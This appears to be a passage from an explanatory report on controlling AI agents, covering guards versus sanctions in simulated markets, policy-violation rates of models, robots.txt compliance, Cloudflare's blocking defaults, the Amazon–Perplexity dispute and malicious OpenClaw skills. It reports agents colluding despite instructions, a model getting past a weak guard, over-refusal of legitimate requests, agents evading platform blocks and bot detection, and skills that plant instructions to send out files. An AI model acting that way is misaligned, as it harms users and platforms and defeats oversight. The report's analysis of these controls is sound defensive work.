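Blocking also did better than punishment in a simulated marketplace. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents barter goods, and any agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. They added dishonest traders as the simulation went on and measured how much the honest ones gained.

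| Arrangement | Total gain for honest traders |
|---|---|
| A neutral party that guarantees both sides deliver | 1,556 |
| A regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| A court that hears complaints | 852 |
| Traders pay to punish each other | 685 |

The regulator was adapted from the one in the collusion experiment. Each arrangement was run only once, so the regulator's small lead over communication alone means little. The court and peer punishment did worse than having no mechanism. Agents had to give up points to use either one, and they often left it to others to punish cheats.

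Sanctions still worked well against collusion, probably because the firms' agents were told to maximise profit and a fine could take a whole round's profit. Anchor was told to create conflict, and losing influence did not prevent that. The shoe shop's agent is told to answer customers and settle refunds, so a fine on the shop would not affect it unless someone mentioned the fine in its prompt. The fine might well affect the owner, who could then install a cap.

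Suspension both punishes an agent and blocks it from repeating the violation, so it can stop even an agent that punishment does not deter. If the payment company switches off an agent's refund credentials after three wrongful refunds, the agent cannot issue a fourth, but the shop has still lost the money from the first three.

The collusion experiment used sanctions because a guard can block only an action that it can recognise as forbidden. No single production decision was collusion, since a firm may have good reasons to make less of a product in a given round. The pattern became visible only over several rounds, after customers had already paid the higher prices. A wrongful refund is usually much easier to identify in advance, so the shop has less need to rely on punishment.

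### Why one written rule worked and another didn't

The rule about the restricted file prohibited one recognisable action and described an acceptable alternative, while the constitution prohibited a pattern of behaviour that an agent might not recognise in its own decisions. The constitution also instructed each agent to choose quantities that would maximise its own firm's profit, and profit was the motive for dividing the market.

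Following the file rule also meant giving up little, since an agent that asked for approval earned 9 points instead of 10. In Lin and colleagues' market, competing instead of colluding costs each firm about a fifth of its profit every round. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents obey rules more readily when they have to give up less. The file experiment also provides some direct evidence that incentives affect agents' behavior. Without any rule, agents improperly sent the file outside in none of the episodes where using the internal specialist earned just as many points, but in 20.8% of those where it earned only 2.

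Some rules are hard to follow because the agent lacks the necessary facts. Wu and Gong added a few sentences of general company rules to the prompts of agents that could not see the details needed to apply them. Violations fell from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, but that still left 41% of the cases ending in a violation. A guard with access to the missing records has an advantage here, because rewording the prompt cannot give the agent those facts.

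The choice of model matters less when an external program checks the model's actions. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested AI models that help respond to security incidents, giving models from two companies the same policy text. The models proposed different actions, but violations fell towards zero for both once an external program checked the proposals against the policy.

### Would current agents behave the same way?

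Most of the models in these experiments were small or are no longer current, so their violation rates are weak evidence about the agents a shop would use today. Abdullah X repeated the hardest cases with three larger models. They broke the rule in 40.3% of episodes when nobody had told them about it, in 13.9% with the weaker guard, and in none with the detailed rule or the better guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the weaker guard in 25% of its episodes, so a more capable model did not make up for the guard's flaw. A capable agent should, if anything, be better at finding such flaws.

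A newer model had more trouble with written policies in a different test. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a company's policy, for instance by making a transfer above a limit. The model broke the policy in 98.5% of cases when it hadn't seen it. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to 14.8%, but the model also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests.

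Shang and colleagues also tested separate AI models as guards. The best, which they had trained for the job, let violations through in 8.2% of cases, and the worst in 32.5%. Several of the guards did worse than putting the policy in the agent's prompt. These guards had to interpret the policy and could misread it, as the agent could, whereas the better guard in the file experiment compared each action with a fixed permission. They also had a harder job than they would have in practice, because they judged the proposals of an agent that hadn't seen the policy. A company would presumably give the policy to both.

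Collusion may remain a problem for newer agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tests of Claude models in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) as a case of agents colluding despite instructions not to.

The tasks were also much simpler than real work. In the file experiment, the agent could take at most six actions, chosen from a short list, and the software could identify every forbidden one. A working agent may write emails, run programs and continue for hours, so it can break a rule in many more ways that the guard's designer did not foresee. The guard's zero violations show that a correct check, based on a reliable record, can stop every action it covers, but they don't show how much of an agent's real work such a check could cover.

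None of the three experiments combined the detailed written rule with a sound guard, though a careful team would probably use both. Besides reducing attempts, the rule might help agents finish some of the seven jobs they left unfinished after the guard blocked them, because it specifies the permitted route.

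## What happens when platforms decide which agents may enter?

The shoe shop can limit what its own refund agent does, but it can't install a guard in the shopping agents that customers send to its website. It can only decide whether to admit them. This kind of platform gating can work without cooperation from an agent's developer or user. The shop is subject to gating too, because the payment company decides whether the shop's refund agent may connect.

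### How a platform turns an agent away

A platform first has to tell agents from people. The simplest way is to read the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser or bot sends with its requests to identify itself, but any program can send a false one. A stronger method is for the agent's operator to sign each request with a secret key, so that the platform can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows who sent the agent, but not whether the agent will behave well. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposed standard for such signatures, which was still a draft in September 2026.

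A platform that can identify agents can refuse any it hasn't registered. If it runs a marketplace for add-ons, it can review each one before listing it. It can also revoke an agent's access by cancelling its credentials. Revocation protects every user at once, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

Agents that don't identify themselves are harder to stop. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite one study in which researchers could tell browsing agents from people by their behaviour, and another in which puzzles and similar challenges did not reliably keep agents out.

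### Asking crawlers to stay away

Websites have dealt with a simpler version of this problem since the 1990s. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, originally for search engines and now also for training AI models. A site can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each crawler may read. The crawler's operator chooses whether to obey the file, so robots.txt is a written norm. With server-side blocking, the server checks each request and sends blocked crawlers an error instead of the page.

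Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how well bots comply with the written norm. They posted three increasingly strict versions of the robots.txt file on a Duke University website for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second allowed most bots to read only one section, and the third told most bots to read nothing. Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. The table shows the share of each bot's activity that complied.

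| Bot | Operator promises to obey | Delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

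Several well-known AI bots obeyed the full ban completely, so the low average doesn't mean that AI companies in general ignore robots.txt. But Applebot's results show that a promise to comply didn't reliably predict compliance. Compliance was lowest, at 1%, among headless browsers, which programs run without a visible window and which often don't identify their operators.

The decline from 62% to 26% exaggerates the effect of strictness. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before being asked to, and a bot that visited only once counted as complying. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a crawler that obeyed the full ban by staying away had little effect on them. Some violations may have come from bots impersonating well-known ones.

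A bot can also miss a rule because it hasn't read the latest version. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week. A site owner who changes the file today may therefore wait more than a week for most of these bots to read the change.

Many site owners want to refuse AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites Fletcher's finding that a large share of the most-used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler by the end of 2023. It also cites a study that found a small but growing number of sites explicitly inviting AI crawlers.

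### Cloudflare changes the default

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can refuse a request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains, as Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear recount in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. This put a control in place even for owners who had never heard of robots.txt.

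Five months later, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it had blocked more than 416 billion AI bot requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare says it has fended off 416 billion AI bot scrape requests*. If the sites had relied on robots.txt alone, the bots could have ignored it and taken those pages. But the figure doesn't show how much less material AI companies collected, because one crawler can request the same page many times and may find a copy of the text elsewhere. Comparing what the crawlers obtained before and after the change would be more informative.

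Google's crawler is the main gap in blocking by default. Search Engine Land reported Prince's complaint that Google combines search and AI crawling, so a site that wants to appear in search results can't easily refuse the AI use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar complaint in July and added that this puts other companies that train models at a disadvantage, because a site can block them without losing its search traffic. Blocking by default may therefore burden a small newcomer more than the largest company in the market.

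Cloudflare has since extended its controls to agents. Its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) divides AI traffic into search, training and agents, which act in real time. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers from pages that display ads on new domains, according to *Your site, your rules* (2026). The company says it aims to keep traffic that brings sites readers and revenue, and to block traffic that only takes their content. This aim is commercial, and the rule doesn't distinguish careful agents from reckless ones. The shoe shop's product pages carry no ads, so this default would not keep shopping agents out.

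### Agents that announce themselves

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested how often merchants block agents that identify themselves. They sent a simple bot and a headless browser to 555 merchant sites, and both programs gave their names and a link to their operator. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). That share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

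Some of the failures may have been pages that did not load properly for a program, rather than deliberate refusals. The merchants also had no reason to recognise these bots, and might have admitted a famous company's agent. The researchers' employer has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and the researchers visited each site only briefly. The results still suggest that an honest agent will often fail to get in.

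They also examined four large merchants more closely. Three refused both programs on the pages that showed their offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could still view public pages on those three sites, and its user-agent string didn't reveal that an AI was involved. Deciding which agents may enter based on how they identify themselves gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

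### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is partly about whether agents identify themselves. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and complained that Perplexity had deliberately configured Comet not to, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to Amazon's complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the barrier.

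Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered the case (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

On August 4 the appeals court threw the order out. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the decision turned on the way Comet works:

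1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries them out in the user's account.

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers.

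The decision was narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court declined to set general rules for agents and left other claims against Perplexity open. The court also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The decision removed one legal means of stopping agents that evade a platform's access restrictions, but it did not require Amazon to let them in.

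Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The dispute is now about whether Amazon's terms can keep Comet out, which the August ruling did not decide.

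Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a popup about "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

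### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Restricting which add-ons a platform accepts has a clearer safety purpose. Users of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. At first, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill. In February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Most included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really password-stealing software.

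OpenClaw responded by letting users report suspicious skills and hiding any that collected more than three reports. Later that month it began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it harmless, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It also repeats the scans daily, which can catch skills that changed after approval or attacks the scanner could not previously recognise.

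Koi counted malicious skills before the scanning began, so measuring how many the scanner now keeps out would take a second audit by the same method. OpenClaw warned that scanning would miss some attacks. A skill can contain no harmful code and still instruct the agent, in plain English, to send a file to a stranger. Blocking new downloads also doesn't remove a skill that a user has already installed.

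### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

Amazon's restrictions on shopping agents are more controversial than a block on password-stealing software would be, because Amazon also has something to gain from them. Perplexity says Amazon's lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with customers when agents do the buying.

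Amazon's arguments mix the two motives. Hidden agents and stored passwords are reasonable security concerns. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which has little to do with security. Its spokesperson said agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". On that view, Amazon could refuse an agent that identified itself and never handled a password.

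The security concerns may still be sincere, since a company can have both motives. A useful check is whether the platform holds its own agent to the same rules and admits a rival that meets them. Letting outsiders verify this would make favouritism harder, as it did for the dishonest guard operator in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town.

### What users lose

A customer may want a particular agent because it compares prices across shops, or because it ignores the sponsored products that a store's own assistant would recommend. The appeals court gave this some weight, saying that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

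Contract law could make things worse for users, because they are the ones who agreed to the terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, worries that people could face legal risks for ordinary browsing if they had to check every site's terms first. But he also recognizes that site owners need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, and that Amazon had made its wishes clear.

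Gates also stop people by mistake. Suppose the shoe shop has 1,000 visitors a day, ten of them agents, and installs a detector that catches 95% of agents but wrongly flags 2% of people. It will turn away nine or ten agents and about 20 human customers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever agents are a small share of visitors. A detector that looks for ordinary mouse movements could be especially likely to flag someone who navigates by keyboard or voice. A person who can't use a standard website at all may depend on an agent to shop, so blocking even a correctly identified agent can harm them.

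### Do blocked users switch to agents that no gate reaches?

The most serious safety objection is that gates could push people towards less careful agents. Amazon can write to Meta or sue Perplexity, but it has nobody comparable to approach if a user runs an open-source agent on an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) and lets it use an ordinary browser. Such an agent may also lack the protections a large company builds into its product.

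Tools for evading bot detection are easy to find. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested six popular web agents and found such features in all the open-source ones. Crawl4AI and BrowserUse advertise them in their documentation. Commercial developers may also try to get around barriers, as Comet's alleged update suggests.

None of this shows how many people change agents after a block. The users who saw Amazon's popup might have downloaded another agent, but most could more easily have done their own shopping. When Microsoft blocked macros, criminals switched to other file types, but they had far more to gain from getting around a block than someone buying a stroller does. A platform could measure displacement by introducing a block in some regions before others and comparing how many visits in each look automated but aren't identified as coming from an agent. Amazon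 has not published such a comparison.

### Making a gate fairer

Common standards could reduce the conflict between safety and competition. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site states what agents may do there. A shop could, for example, allow agents to read prices and fill a basket but require them to leave payment to the customer. Agents can ignore such a file, just as they can ignore robots.txt. It would be more useful if agents also signed their requests, because the server could then recognise each registered agent, hold it to the published rules and refuse it after a violation without turning away all the others.

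A neutral standard still leaves the platform free to write unfair rules. Competition law can address some of them, particularly when a dominant company shuts out rivals to protect its own agent. But such cases are slow, and a small developer could go out of business before winning one. A quick appeal to someone outside the team that imposed the block would help more with ordinary mistakes. Requiring the platform to name the rule the agent broke would also help, because the developer would then know what to fix.

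The shoe shop's payment company could run a gate of this kind, admitting any refund agent that signs its requests and accepts a spending cap, whether the agent comes from a large developer, a start-up or the payment company itself. The cap would limit the damage from an agent that passed registration and misbehaved later. Registration should be quick and free, because an honest developer who faces weeks of paperwork may have the agent log in as the shop's owner instead.
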